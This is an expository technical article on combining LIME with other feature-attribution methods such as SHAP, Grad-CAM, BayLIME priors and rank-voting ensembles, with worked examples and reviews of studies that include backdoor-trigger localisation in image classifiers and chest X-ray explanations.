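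Infidelity also has a best attribution, which Yeh and colleagues derive in closed form, though LIME doesn't usually compute it. With removals coded as ones and zeros, it is a least-squares fit of the output changes on the removed features, with no intercept. For the small model it gives (4.25, 1.25, 1.25), with an infidelity of 0.3125, and no ensemble can have a lower one. A real image can have more pixels than the number of removals a user can compute, and the fit then needs a stabilising term. An ensemble has only a few weights to estimate, which is one practical reason to combine existing attributions instead of solving for a new one.

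### The openings that remain

A combination can still improve on LIME when one of the conditions fails.

Ridge regression gives up some accuracy on L for smaller coefficients. With only eight masks and a ridge penalty of 1, LIME's coefficients for the small model shrink by a third to (2.67, 0.67, 0.67), and its error rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Occlusion's error, with its intercept refitted, is also 0.75. Averaging the two explanations gives (3.33, 1.33, 1.33) and lowers the error to 0.417 because it undoes part of the shrinkage. Removing the penalty would lower the error further, to 0.25.

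Combining methods may also raise fidelity when the number of features is limited. LIME selects features with lasso and then refits their coefficients, which are the best possible only for the selected features. Lasso may choose a poor set, and another method's ranking may supply a better one.

Averaging can raise fidelity when each LIME run uses few samples. LIME's fit is optimal on the masks it used, but a user usually cares about the others too. Han and colleagues observe that implementations of LIME don't hold back any altered copies for validation, so they can overfit a small sample. Suppose one run on the small model uses only the four masks with at most one feature missing, and another uses the four with at most one feature present. The first run gives coefficients of (4, 2, 2) and the second gives (4, 0, 0). Each surrogate fits its own masks exactly but has a mean squared error of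 1 on all eight. Averaging the two surrogates gives (4, 1, 1) and an error of 0.5, while fitting a single surrogate to all eight masks gives an error of 0.25. One larger run therefore makes better use of the same number of masks than averaging several small runs, if the user can arrange it.

LIME's explanation is optimal only for the weights it used, so an average can have higher fidelity on another neighbourhood or test. The equal average of LIME and occlusion, (4, 1.5, 1.5), is the least-squares answer for a neighbourhood in which each feature stays present with probability 0.75. In that neighbourhood the average has an error of 0.141, against 0.234 for each member with its intercept refitted. In this example, averaging the two methods is equivalent to choosing a neighbourhood between theirs, and a single LIME run with a kernel width of about 0.95 would have given the same scores.

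LIME is optimal only among linear surrogates, so a richer surrogate, such as HF-LIME's splines or a linear model with an added z2·z3 term, can have higher fidelity. This improvement comes from the surrogate's form rather than from combining methods.

### Errors that the members share

Averaging cancels errors only where the methods err differently. In the small model, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and equal-weight LIME all give (4, 1, 1), so their average has the same infidelity as each of them, 0.5. LIME and occlusion give different attributions, but both score feature 1 at 4, while the best attribution scores it at 4.25. No weighted average of the two can change that score, so the lowest infidelity they can reach together is 0.333, compared with 0.3125 for the best attribution.

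More members don't remove a shared error. Suppose each of M methods has an infidelity of 1, and the product of any two methods' errors averages c over the test. The infidelity of their equal average is then

c + (1 − c)/M

With c = 0.8, averaging seven methods lowers the infidelity to 0.83, and adding more cannot lower it below 0.8. If the seven methods had unrelated errors (c = 0), the infidelity would still be 0.14.

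In practice, c is likely to be high. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that attribution methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar results. Methods also share settings. If LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all fill a missing patch with its mean colour, all three give a patch of plain blue sky a score near zero, and so does their average. An infidelity test that uses the same fill won't reveal the problem, because the fill hardly changes the model's output in the test either. Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by all members can compromise the ensemble, and recommend a diverse set of methods.

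An ensemble's members can also come from one method. Yeh and colleagues average a single method's explanations over inputs close to the one being explained, as SmoothGrad does with derivatives. In most of their experiments, this made the explanations more stable and lowered their infidelity. Averaging can cancel errors that vary between nearby inputs, but not an error that the method repeats on every one.

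### No explanation is faithful in every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations that approximate a black box f with a simpler model g. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any g of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. However closely an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For linear surrogates of the small model, d is 0.25 in squared error, because the interaction makes every linear surrogate wrong by at least 0.5 on some mask. An average of linear surrogates is also linear, so the theorem applies to it too.

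The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. Their experiment is more practical evidence. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, explained 100 of its predictions, and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should leave the prediction almost unchanged. Which methods did best depended largely on how the features were altered. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when random noise was added.

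Averaging can fail as a hedge for a user who doesn't know which test matters. In the small model, suppose half the removals take out one feature at random and half take out all three. LIME's infidelity is then 0.33, occlusion's is 2 and the average's is 0.58. A mixture of tests is itself a test, so the same condition for beating the best member applies.

### Complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger limit for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is measured here from the mean output over a set of baseline inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

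If a model depends on only one feature, the two properties require that feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the mean output at the baseline. Suppose the feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. One model's output rises steadily from 1 at the baseline to 3 at the input. Another's rises from 1 to 4 at the halfway point, then falls to 3 at the input. Every complete and linear method gives the feature a score of 2 in both models. But a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a user can't tell from the score which way to change the feature.

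Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for nearly any question about how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The model class must include simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, and the baseline must lie partly outside the range of the small changes. Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing.

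Averaging doesn't avoid this problem, because an average of complete methods is complete, and an average of linear methods with fixed weights is linear. Varying the weights by input doesn't help with the two models above either, because every complete and linear member gives the same score of 2. Any weighted average or median of those scores is therefore also 2, and their spread is zero.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's scores are not complete in general, but that doesn't make LIME reliable. A version that only switches the feature between 1 and 0 gets the same two outputs from both models, so it also gives 2 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues tested a version that samples close to the input with Gaussian noise. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each feature, they asked whether raising it would raise the output, and whether changing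 it made the output vary more than changing 80% of other features did. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance almost everywhere. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. For questions like these, averaging SHAP with a local method could dilute the only useful explanation in the ensemble.

The theorem concerns guarantees over all models in a class and small changes to a feature. It doesn't imply that SHAP scores badly on infidelity when the test sets features to their baseline values, and Shapley values are optimal for one such test. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about f from an explanation and reaches a compatible conclusion. Common methods are uninformative under weak or no assumptions about f, but become informative if the user can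 assume that f is simple or robust. Averaging explanations adds no such assumption and can discard information. For example, a user can infer that features 2 and 3 interact by comparing LIME's (4, 1, 1) with occlusion's (4, 2, 2), but not from the average (4, 1.5, 1.5) alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly. To find out whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output, a user can vary those pixels at random and check whether the output changes. They calculate that, if the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it comes with a guarantee for the specific question being tested, which an ensemble of attributions lacks.

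### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit concerning a different kind of average. They show that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it follows the model's own attributions, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it orders every pair of features. "Complete" here does not mean that scores add up to a total. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

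If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run a model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking has to reverse the two features between these models, so it can't also be stable across training runs. Averaging LIME with SHAP doesn't resolve this conflict, because if both methods rank the features correctly for each model, their average reverses the order too.

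DASH, the remedy Caraker and colleagues propose, averages the absolute SHAP values of many retrained models. On synthetic data with groups of five correlated features, two features in the same group swapped rank between runs 16% to 19% of the time for single models, and 3% to 4% of the time for averages over 25 models. As the number of models grows, two interchangeable features approach a tie. The tie fairly summarizes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it can be a poor description of the model in use, which may rely on only one of them. For users who need to know what that model does, Caraker and colleagues advise also reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning that retraining could change them.

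## What happened when LIME was combined with another method?

LIME's coefficients are least reliable when it has few altered copies to learn from, because chance then strongly affects the fit. Another method's scores could supply some of the missing information. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of LIME that starts from such scores and corrects them with LIME's own samples.

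Their motivating example is a photograph that the Inception V3 network labels as a Bernese mountain dog. LIME could run the network on only about 100 altered copies of the photograph within a 20-second limit, and three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different parts of the picture. Using more copies makes the result steadier, but the running time rises in proportion.

### Another method's scores as a prior

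In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an estimate made before seeing the data, together with a degree of confidence in it. BayLIME's prior consists of μ₀, a list of scores from another source, and λ, the confidence in those scores. A further number, α, describes how closely the outputs of f follow a linear model: the smaller the errors, the larger α. BayLIME's coefficients β are the ones that minimise

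α · Σ w·(y − x·β)² + λ · ‖β − μ₀‖²

Here x is a mask or altered input, y is the output of f on it, and w is LIME's closeness weight. If μ₀ is all zeros, this is ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of λ/α. BayLIME keeps the ridge penalty but pulls the coefficients towards the other method's scores instead of zero.

With one feature and the same weight w on all n samples, setting the derivative to zero gives

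β · (λ + α·w·Σx²) = λ·μ₀ + α·w·Σxy

LIME's own estimate, without a penalty, is b = Σxy/Σx². For the numerical columns of a table, LIME draws x from a standard normal distribution, so Σx² is close to n. The formula then becomes a weighted sum:

β = [λ / (λ + α·w·n)] · μ₀ + [α·w·n / (λ + α·w·n)] · b

BayLIME counts the prior as λ samples and the new data as α·w·n samples. If λ is 50 and α·w is 1, the prior has 50/200, or 25%, of the weight when n is 150, and 50/1,000, or 5%, when n is 950. If the prior score is 2 and LIME's estimate is 1, BayLIME gives 1.25 with 150 samples and 1.05 with 950.

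Each superpixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so Σx² is about n/2 and the prior has more weight. In the same example, the prior's share would be 40% at 150 samples and 9.5% at 950. If the regression has a free intercept, only the variation of x around its mean counts, and n/2 becomes n/4.

On the small model f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3, the eight masks therefore count as two samples. With occlusion's (4, 2, 2) as the prior and λ = α = w = 1, the prior has a weight of one third, and BayLIME's formula gives (4, 1.33, 1.33). This happens to be the weighted average of LIME and occlusion with the lowest infidelity, 0.333 against LIME's 0.5. Its surrogate error on the eight masks is 0.306 against LIME's 0.25, because LIME minimizes this error among linear surrogates. With λ = 2, the result is the equal average of LIME and occlusion, (4, 1.5, 1.5).

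BayLIME differs from a fixed average when the samples provide more information about some features than others, because it relies on the other method mainly where LIME has little evidence. Suppose 100 masks leave out one superpixel 50 times and another only 4 times, the superpixels vary independently, w is 1 and λ/α is 5. With a free intercept, the prior has a weight of about 17% for the first superpixel and 57% for the second.

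### Where the prior comes from

Zhao and colleagues took priors from three sources: LIME explanations of similar inputs, Grad-CAM maps, and a tool that searches networks for hidden triggers. They also tested a version with no outside information, which sets μ₀ to zero and fits λ and α to the samples. This version was indistinguishable from LIME in their repeatability tests, which suggests that the other versions' difference from LIME came from the outside information rather than the Bayesian calculation.

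Priors from similar inputs made BayLIME's explanations vary less between runs than LIME's. Zhao and colleagues repeated each explanation 200 times on a dataset of Boston house prices and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's agreement was very low with fewer than about 200 samples, and informative priors raised it. These priors also made the explanations less sensitive to kernel width in another experiment, which used 5,000 pairs of widths.

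Neither result shows higher fidelity. The prior is the same in every run and doesn't depend on the kernel, so an explanation based on the prior alone would be the same every time. Giving the prior more weight therefore makes the explanation more stable, whether or not the prior is accurate.

### Grad-CAM as the prior

Zhao and colleagues tested fidelity with Grad-CAM as the prior. They averaged the Grad-CAM map over each superpixel, rescaled the averages to match the size of LIME's coefficients, and used the results as μ₀. The fitting procedure estimated α from the samples.

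They set λ from the dimensions of the network. Inception V3 uses input pictures of 299×299 pixels, and its last convolutional layer produces 2,048 grids of 8×8. They treated each grid as an altered copy of the picture and weighted it by the ratio of the side lengths, 8/299, so λ = 2,048 × 8/299 = 54.8. The same calculation gives 68.5 for Xception and 64 for ResNet-50.

This choice of λ is a rough convention, because it depends on the size of the network's layers, not on how accurate its Grad-CAM maps are. λ can be read as a number of samples only if α·w is 1. If the surrogate's typical error were 0.1 on a probability scale, α would be 100, and a λ of 54.8 would count for about half a sample at full weight. Even that λ could matter for combinations of superpixels that a small set of masks barely separates.

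Zhao and colleagues compared BayLIME with LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM on the deletion and insertion metrics. For each of the three networks, they used sample sizes of 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, with 1,000 random ImageNet pictures at each size. BayLIME had better average scores than LIME and KernelSHAP. Grad-CAM, which uses no random samples, did better than BayLIME only when there were fewer samples than superpixels. They conclude that BayLIME has the best fidelity of the four at roughly 100 to 400 samples, which they consider the practical range.

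BayLIME's lead over LIME shrank as the number of samples grew, as expected from the weighted sum. The gain is therefore mainly a saving in computation, because Grad-CAM adds very little computing time, while more LIME samples require more runs of the network. The prior is less useful to someone who can run thousands of samples.

This is a comparison with the best member, which is stronger evidence than beating the average of LIME and Grad-CAM. But deletion and insertion test only the order of the superpixels, so the result doesn't show that BayLIME's coefficients predict changes in output more accurately. The comparison also leaves out a plain average of the LIME and Grad-CAM scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain requires BayLIME's regression and how much would come from any sensible mixture.

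The results for ResNet-50 show a weakness in the way λ is set. Grad-CAM performed noticeably worse on this network than the other methods, even when those methods had few samples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that stretching Grad-CAM's 7×7 map to 224×224 pixels loses too much detail. Yet the prior's λ was higher for ResNet-50 (64) than for Inception V3 (54.8), where Grad-CAM did better.

If its prior comes from Grad-CAM, BayLIME needs access to the network's internal layers and derivatives, so it can't explain a model that is available only through an online service. Occlusion or KernelSHAP could supply a prior for such a model, but both use the same kind of evidence as LIME, whereas Grad-CAM can add information that LIME's samples don't contain.

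### The planted-trigger test

In another test, Zhao and colleagues explained two traffic-sign classifiers that had learned to give a wrong answer whenever a small planted pattern, the trigger, appeared in the picture. They knew where the trigger was, so they could check whether an explanation found it.

The prior in this test came from Neural Cleanse, a tool that estimates what a hidden trigger looks like, rather than Grad-CAM. Its estimate is often slightly misplaced, so Zhao and colleagues spread it into a smooth heat map before using it as μ₀. They then highlighted the top-scoring squares until the highlighted area had as many pixels as the real trigger.

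They measured overlap as the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the area that the two cover together. They also measured the average distance from the highlighted squares to the trigger, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. The table gives averages over 500 pictures:

| Network and measure | Neural Cleanse alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
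| TrojanAttack, overlap (higher is better) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| BadNet, distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack, distance (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME overlapped the trigger more than either of its sources did on both networks. On BadNet, even a prior that did not overlap the trigger helped, because it was close by and the smoothing spread some of its score onto the trigger. The gains are modest. If the explanation and the trigger are the same size, the increase in overlap from 0.385 to 0.406 on BadNet means that the explanation covered about 58% of the trigger instead of 56%. On TrojanAttack, the same calculation gives an increase from about 75% to 78%.

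BayLIME did better than LIME on distance but worse than Neural Cleanse. Zhao and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest possible trigger, so its estimate is close to the real trigger but may not overlap it at all. A user who wants to know roughly where the trigger is would therefore do better with Neural Cleanse alone than with BayLIME, which uses it as a prior.

The planted trigger is a better reference than a box a person draws around an object, because the trigger is known to cause the wrong prediction. But a network may respond to only part of the pattern, and a faithful explanation would then leave out the rest. The experiment also used a prior designed for this kind of flaw, so it shows that a relevant second source can improve LIME, but not that Grad-CAM would help find triggers.

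### What if the prior is wrong?

BayLIME's most obvious weakness is that a bad prior makes the explanation worse. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists this as BayLIME's limitation in its comparison of LIME variants. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanation "consistently and robustly bad", because the properties that make BayLIME steady would also preserve the error.

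In reply, they distinguish a prior that reflects the model's real behaviour from one that produces explanations people like. They reject the second kind because using it amounts to choosing the answer in advance. They argue that nobody can be certain a prior is good, so a user should treat it as evidence and discard it only for a sound reason. A tool that has been reliable before is a reasonable source of priors. They add that every Bayesian method depends on good priors.

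The reply is a reason to use uncertain evidence, but not to give it any particular weight. Suppose BayLIME's prior for the small model comes from the bad method in the previous section, which scores the features (0, 3, 3). With λ = α = w = 1, the prior again has a weight of one third. The combined scores are (2.67, 1.67, 1.67), with an infidelity of 1.17, more than twice LIME's 0.5. With eighty masks instead of eight, in the same proportions, the prior's weight would fall to 1/21 and the infidelity to 0.51.

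More samples therefore reduce both the damage from a bad prior and the benefit of a good one, so BayLIME is most useful, but also most risky, with small samples. A user can test a prior source in advance by explaining other inputs with and without it and comparing the infidelity on fresh masks. This test would also be a better basis for choosing λ than the size of a network's layers.

### Combining versions of LIME

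A user can also combine several LIME explanations that differ only in their settings. Decker and colleagues made six versions. They divided the picture into either square patches or superpixels made by SLIC, an alternative to quickshift, and ran each division with no sparsity penalty, a low one and a high one.

The right amount of sparsity depends on how many parts of the picture matter to the prediction, which the user doesn't know in advance. Decker and colleagues used object size as a rough guide. They took 200 random ImageNet pictures in which the object filled less than 20% of the frame and 200 in which it filled more than 60%. For each picture, an optimiser weighted the six versions to make the combination both faithful and stable.

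The optimiser gave sparser versions significantly more weight for small objects than for large ones, on both VGG16 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer. For one picture of a small object, the combination used only the two sparsest versions. This suggests that a single sparsity setting doesn't suit every image.

Decker and colleagues conclude that their approach improves individual methods, but for the main experiment they report only the weights, not the infidelity of the combined LIME or of the best of the six versions. The weights don't show how much the infidelity improved. If two versions had nearly identical errors and infidelities of 0.50 and 0.51, an optimiser could put all the weight on the first even though its infidelity is only 0.01 lower. Object size is also an imperfect guide to what the network uses, since a network may recognise a small boat mainly from the water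 around it.

Some versions of LIME build the averaging into the surrogate. Knab and colleagues describe BMB-LIME, which uses the same type of spline as HF-LIME but combines surrogates fitted to resampled data (bootstrap aggregation) to make the explanation more stable. Because these surrogates share their neighbourhood and their way of hiding features, combining them can cancel only sampling noise.

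### LIME, SHAP and Anchor

In *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021) weight each method by scores that the user considers important. They combine LIME and SHAP with Anchor, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule. Anchor doesn't give graded scores, so a feature gets 1 if it is in the rule and 0 if it isn't.

They use three quality scores:

- Consistency is high if a method gives similar explanations for different models trained on the same task.
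- Stability is high if a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs.
- The area under the loss curve is the accuracy lost as the least important features are altered first, so lower is better.

The user decides how much each quality score matters, for example 0.8 for consistency and 0.1 for each of the others. Multiplying the scores by these numbers and adding them gives each method k an ensemble score, ESₖ. The combined attribution is

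φ = Σ ESₖ·γₖ·φₖ / Σ ESₖ

where γₖ puts the methods on a common scale. If LIME has an ensemble score of 0.8 and SHAP has 0.9, their weights are 47% and 53%. Methods with similar scores therefore end up close to a plain average. The loss-curve area has to be reversed before it enters the sum, because otherwise a worse method would get more weight.

Bobek and colleagues tested an ensemble of LIME and SHAP on an artificial dataset with two classifiers. When they gave most weight to consistency, the ensemble's consistency improved. When they favoured stability, only some explanations became more stable than SHAP's, and overall stability stayed the same or got worse. The method weights can change from one input to the next, so two neighbouring inputs may get different mixtures even if each method is stable. When they favoured the loss curve, the area under it fell overall, but only slightly, because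 both methods already did well.

Only the loss curve measures fidelity. A more consistent method can be less faithful. Suppose a second model, h = 2·z1·z2 + 4·z3, is as accurate as the small model f. Equal-weight LIME gives (4, 1, 1) for f and (1, 1, 4) for h, because the models work differently. A method that gave (2, 2, 2) for both would be perfectly consistent but less faithful to each model.

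Bobek and colleagues then combined all three methods on photographs of facial expressions, weighting consistency and stability equally. They found that the ensemble often highlighted facial features that agreed better with human intuition than those highlighted by any single method, and they suggest that the methods' errors may have cancelled out. But agreement with intuition is a measure of plausibility. They didn't measure fidelity in this experiment, so the result can't show whether any errors about the classifier cancelled out.

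### Combining rules instead of scores

Two of the same researchers later tested LIME, SHAP and Anchor on a much larger scale. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) used 43 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings. Its method turns LIME and SHAP scores into rules by selecting the highest-scoring time steps and finding how far the value at each one can vary without changing the prediction. All three methods then produce rules in the same form, which avoids averaging scores with different units.

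Two measures describe the quality of a rule. Coverage is the share of test series that satisfy the rule. Confidence is the share of those series that the classifier assigns to the same class as the series being explained. Confidence compares the rule with the classifier's predictions, not the true labels, so it is a kind of label agreement.

Mozolewski and colleagues compared several ways of merging the rules. "Union" keeps every condition from every method, "weighted" keeps the conditions with enough support, "lasso" keeps a small set that predicts the class well, and "best" selects one method's whole rule. The combinations generally did not score significantly higher than Anchor alone on measures that multiply confidence by coverage. But the lasso, weighted and best strategies consistently improved on the individual methods that supplied their rules.

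Some of that improvement may not come from combining methods. Long series made some explanations too slow to compute, so all three methods were available for only ten of the 43 datasets (23.3%). The researchers applied lasso and weighted merging to all 43 because these strategies can also refine the rules of a single method. A gain over unrefined LIME rules could therefore come from simplifying those rules. A fairer comparison would apply lasso to LIME's rules alone and to the combined rules on the same datasets.

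High confidence also means little when a rule covers very few recordings. For one recording in the ECG200 dataset, Anchor's rule had two conditions, a confidence of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.20. SHAP's rule had 14 conditions, a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. The test set held 50 of the dataset's 200 recordings, so a coverage of 0.02 is one recording, presumably the one being explained, which automatically satisfies its own rule.

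LIME's rule and SHAP's had the same confidence and coverage. The "best" strategy ranks rules by confidence first and breaks ties in a fixed order, so it chose LIME's rule, which applied to no other recording in the test set.

A simpler alternative to merging methods is to choose one for each input. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) selects SHAP, LIME or Anchor for each case by numerical criteria, then has a language model write an explanation for the user. On heart disease and thyroid cancer data, no method was best on every criterion. LIME had the best balance of fidelity and robustness, with an infidelity of at most 0.30. Choosing one method keeps its scores in their original units, but the selection can only be as good as its criteria.

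*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score to make explanations harder for a deceptive model to manipulate. The paper leaves the question of how well these explanations perform in ordinary use to future work.

### Hybrids that change the samples or the surrogate

Several LIME hybrids from 2025 and 2026 combine LIME with another kind of model instead of another explanation method. The second model improves the altered copies of the input or replaces the linear surrogate, so LIME still produces the only attribution. This can address errors that averaging LIME with SHAP would not, such as those that arise when both methods replace hidden features with unsuitable values.

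*Inpainting Insights* (2026) presents LILI, which fills missing superpixels with realistic image content. The study first tried eight simple fills, including black, the picture's mean colour and the colours of neighbouring superpixels. On a picture of a plaster, LIME ranked the plaster as the most important superpixel with LILI, but not with any of the eight simple fills. The outline of a filled superpixel can reveal what was there, even when a plain fill looks different from the part it replaces. The example suggests that LILI improves LIME's explanations, but this conclusion assumes that the network relied on the plaster, which the picture alone can't establish.

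For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent variations of the input instead of deleting random words. Deleting one word can destroy a sentence's meaning, which matters most in tasks such as detecting abuse, where the meaning depends on several words together. The study reports that these explanations are more stable and plausible than those from random deletion. That doesn't establish their fidelity, and the neighbourhood being explained depends partly on which variations the language model writes.

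Other hybrids replace the surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a neural version of a decision tree to follow f more closely, but this takes more computation. HF-LIME also replaces the surrogate, and Shrestha and colleagues found that its errors were lower than LIME's and varied less between explanations.

### Medical images

In medical imaging, researchers often present LIME alongside Grad-CAM and SHAP but less often combine the three. *An Ensemble Explainability Framework for Multimodal Chest X-ray Disease* (Haruna, Hassan and Mohammed, 2026) reviewed 30 papers on classifying chest X-rays, selected from 945 records. Grad-CAM appeared in 97% of the papers, and about four papers (13%) integrated all three methods.

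Haruna and colleagues found no standard procedure for validating the explanations and too little comparison between methods. The strong results they list, such as scores of 0.85 to 0.96 for classifying disease, measure how well the systems separate sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation can be faithful or misleading regardless of how accurate the classifier is.

Koyyada and Singh (2023), in *Ensemble of explainable artificial intelligence predictions through discriminate regions*, combined LIME, Grad-CAM and saliency maps in a system that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They trained a network on about 3,500 X-rays and used each method to mark the regions that influenced its predictions. Adding each method's marked regions to the original X-rays produced three datasets. They then trained a new network on each dataset and took a majority vote of the three diagnoses.

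The vote therefore combines diagnoses and not attributions. It produces no ensemble explanation whose fidelity anyone could test. The table gives the results on the test pictures, where recall is the share of COVID-19 cases found and precision is the share of positive diagnoses that were correct:

| System | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with Grad-CAM regions | 98.79% | 99.23% | 99.1% |
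| Network with saliency regions | 98.05% | 98.22% | 98.2% |
| Network with LIME regions | 99.62% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Majority vote | 98.85% | 97.88% | 100% |

The majority vote was less accurate than the network with LIME regions, but Koyyada and Singh call this ensemble more reliable because it combines several models. Its recall was 97.88%, so it missed about 2% of positive cases, although they write that it found them all. The network with LIME regions missed none. A standard network, DenseNet121, reached 99.84% accuracy on the original X-rays without marked regions.

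Even a more accurate vote wouldn't have shown that the marked regions were faithful. The marks come from a network that has already classified the picture, so their shape or position may reveal its diagnosis to the next network, just as the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class in ROAR tests.

*Explainable AI Techniques for Interpretable Breast Cancer Classification* treats the two questions separately. It uses a ResNet-50 network and 396 breast scans. In addition to the usual measures of the classifier, it scores Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (a related method that doesn't use derivatives) and LIME individually by insertion and deletion. A medical ensemble could be tested the same way, by adding the combined map as a fourth explanation of the same network and comparing its scores with those of the best single method.

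## Do simple averages and votes beat the best single method?

BayLIME and similar hybrids combine LIME with one carefully chosen method. A simpler approach is to run many methods and average their scores, or take a vote on which features matter most. For squared-error tests, the error and spread identity guarantees that the averaged explanation's error is no larger than the methods' mean error. The average may or may not beat the best single method, depending on the methods and the test, and studies since 2019 have had mixed results.

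### Ten methods on four image datasets

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (April 2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues compared a plain average with four voting rules. They ran ten explanation methods, not including LIME, on ImageNet and three medical datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and breast scans), using the networks ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Two of the methods, occlusion and feature ablation, hide parts of the picture. The other eight, such as Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, pass a signal back through the network.

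Each explanation had to identify the 20 patches of 14×14 pixels that most influenced the prediction. A patch's score was the mean absolute attribution of its pixels. A 224×224-pixel image has 256 such patches, so 20 cover about 8% of it.

In the main test, Xu and colleagues replace the 20 chosen patches with the dataset's mean value and run the network again. They describe the score as the drop in classification performance but mark lower values as better, so the printed numbers are evidently the performance that remains after masking. A standard ResNet-18 classifies about 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so a score of 0.34 means that masking 8% of the picture roughly halved the network's accuracy.

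### How the votes work

A vote uses only each method's ranking of the patches. The Borda count gives a patch 256 points for a first place, 255 for a second place and so on, then adds up the points from all the methods. Sorting the patches by total points gives the same order as sorting them by average rank.

Reciprocal rank fusion gives more weight to the top of each ranking. A patch's score is

Σ 1 / (k + rank)

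where the sum runs over the methods and k is usually 60. Suppose two of three methods rank patch A first and the third ranks it 250th, while all three rank patch B 60th. The Borda count prefers B, whose average rank is 60 against 84 for A. Reciprocal rank fusion prefers A, with 0.036 against 0.025.

The constant k limits how much a single method can influence the combined score. Suppose three methods rank patch C 1, 100 and 100, and patch D 20, 20 and 20. With k = 60, D scores higher (0.038 against 0.029). With k = 0, C would score higher (1.02 against 0.15) because one method ranked it first.

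The other two rules in the comparison compare patches in pairs. Kemeny–Young picks the order that reverses the fewest of the methods' pairwise preferences. The Schulze method takes a majority vote on each pair and uses chains of majorities to resolve cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Reciprocal rank fusion comes from document search. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, used it to merge the results of different search systems. It beat the best single system on three of four standard collections. On the fourth, it scored 0.283, against 0.352 for a ranking that a person had helped to produce. In a pilot test, every value of k they tried from 10 to 100 gave nearly the same result.

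That record may not carry over to explanations. Search systems can make fairly different mistakes, and their results can be checked against human judgments of which documents are relevant. Attribution methods all explain the same network, often with the same baseline value, so their mistakes may be more alike, and nobody has a list of the truly important pixels to check them against.

The earlier example f = 6·z1·z3, with attributions of (5, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 5), shows how much the result can depend on the combining rule. The plain average ranks the useless feature 2 first, which gives a deletion area of 3, compared with 1 for each member. The Borda count ties all three features at 4 points. Reciprocal rank fusion gives a first and a third place slightly more weight than two second places, so feature 2 scores 0.03226 against 0.03227 for each of the others. This puts feature 2 last and gives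 a deletion area of 1, the same as each member's.

But if the same two attributions had come from the model 6·z2, the plain average would have correctly ranked feature 2 first, and reciprocal rank fusion would have wrongly ranked it last. Each rule uses only the attributions, so it produces the same ranking whichever model they came from.

### What the 2026 test found

Xu and colleagues report results for two of their eight dataset-network pairs, both with ResNet-18. "Predictions kept" in the table is the share of predictions that stay the same after masking. Lower is better in every column, and the ranges cover the four voting rules.

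| Explanation | ImageNet, masking score | ImageNet, predictions kept | Skin lesions, masking score | Skin lesions, predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Votes among all ten | 0.35–0.39 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Votes among filtered members | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.54–0.57 |

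The plain average did worse than the best member in all four columns. Voting among all ten methods did not reliably help either. On ImageNet, every such vote had a worse masking score than the best member, and on skin lesions the best of these votes beat the best member by only 0.01. Only votes that left some methods out clearly beat the best member's masking score.

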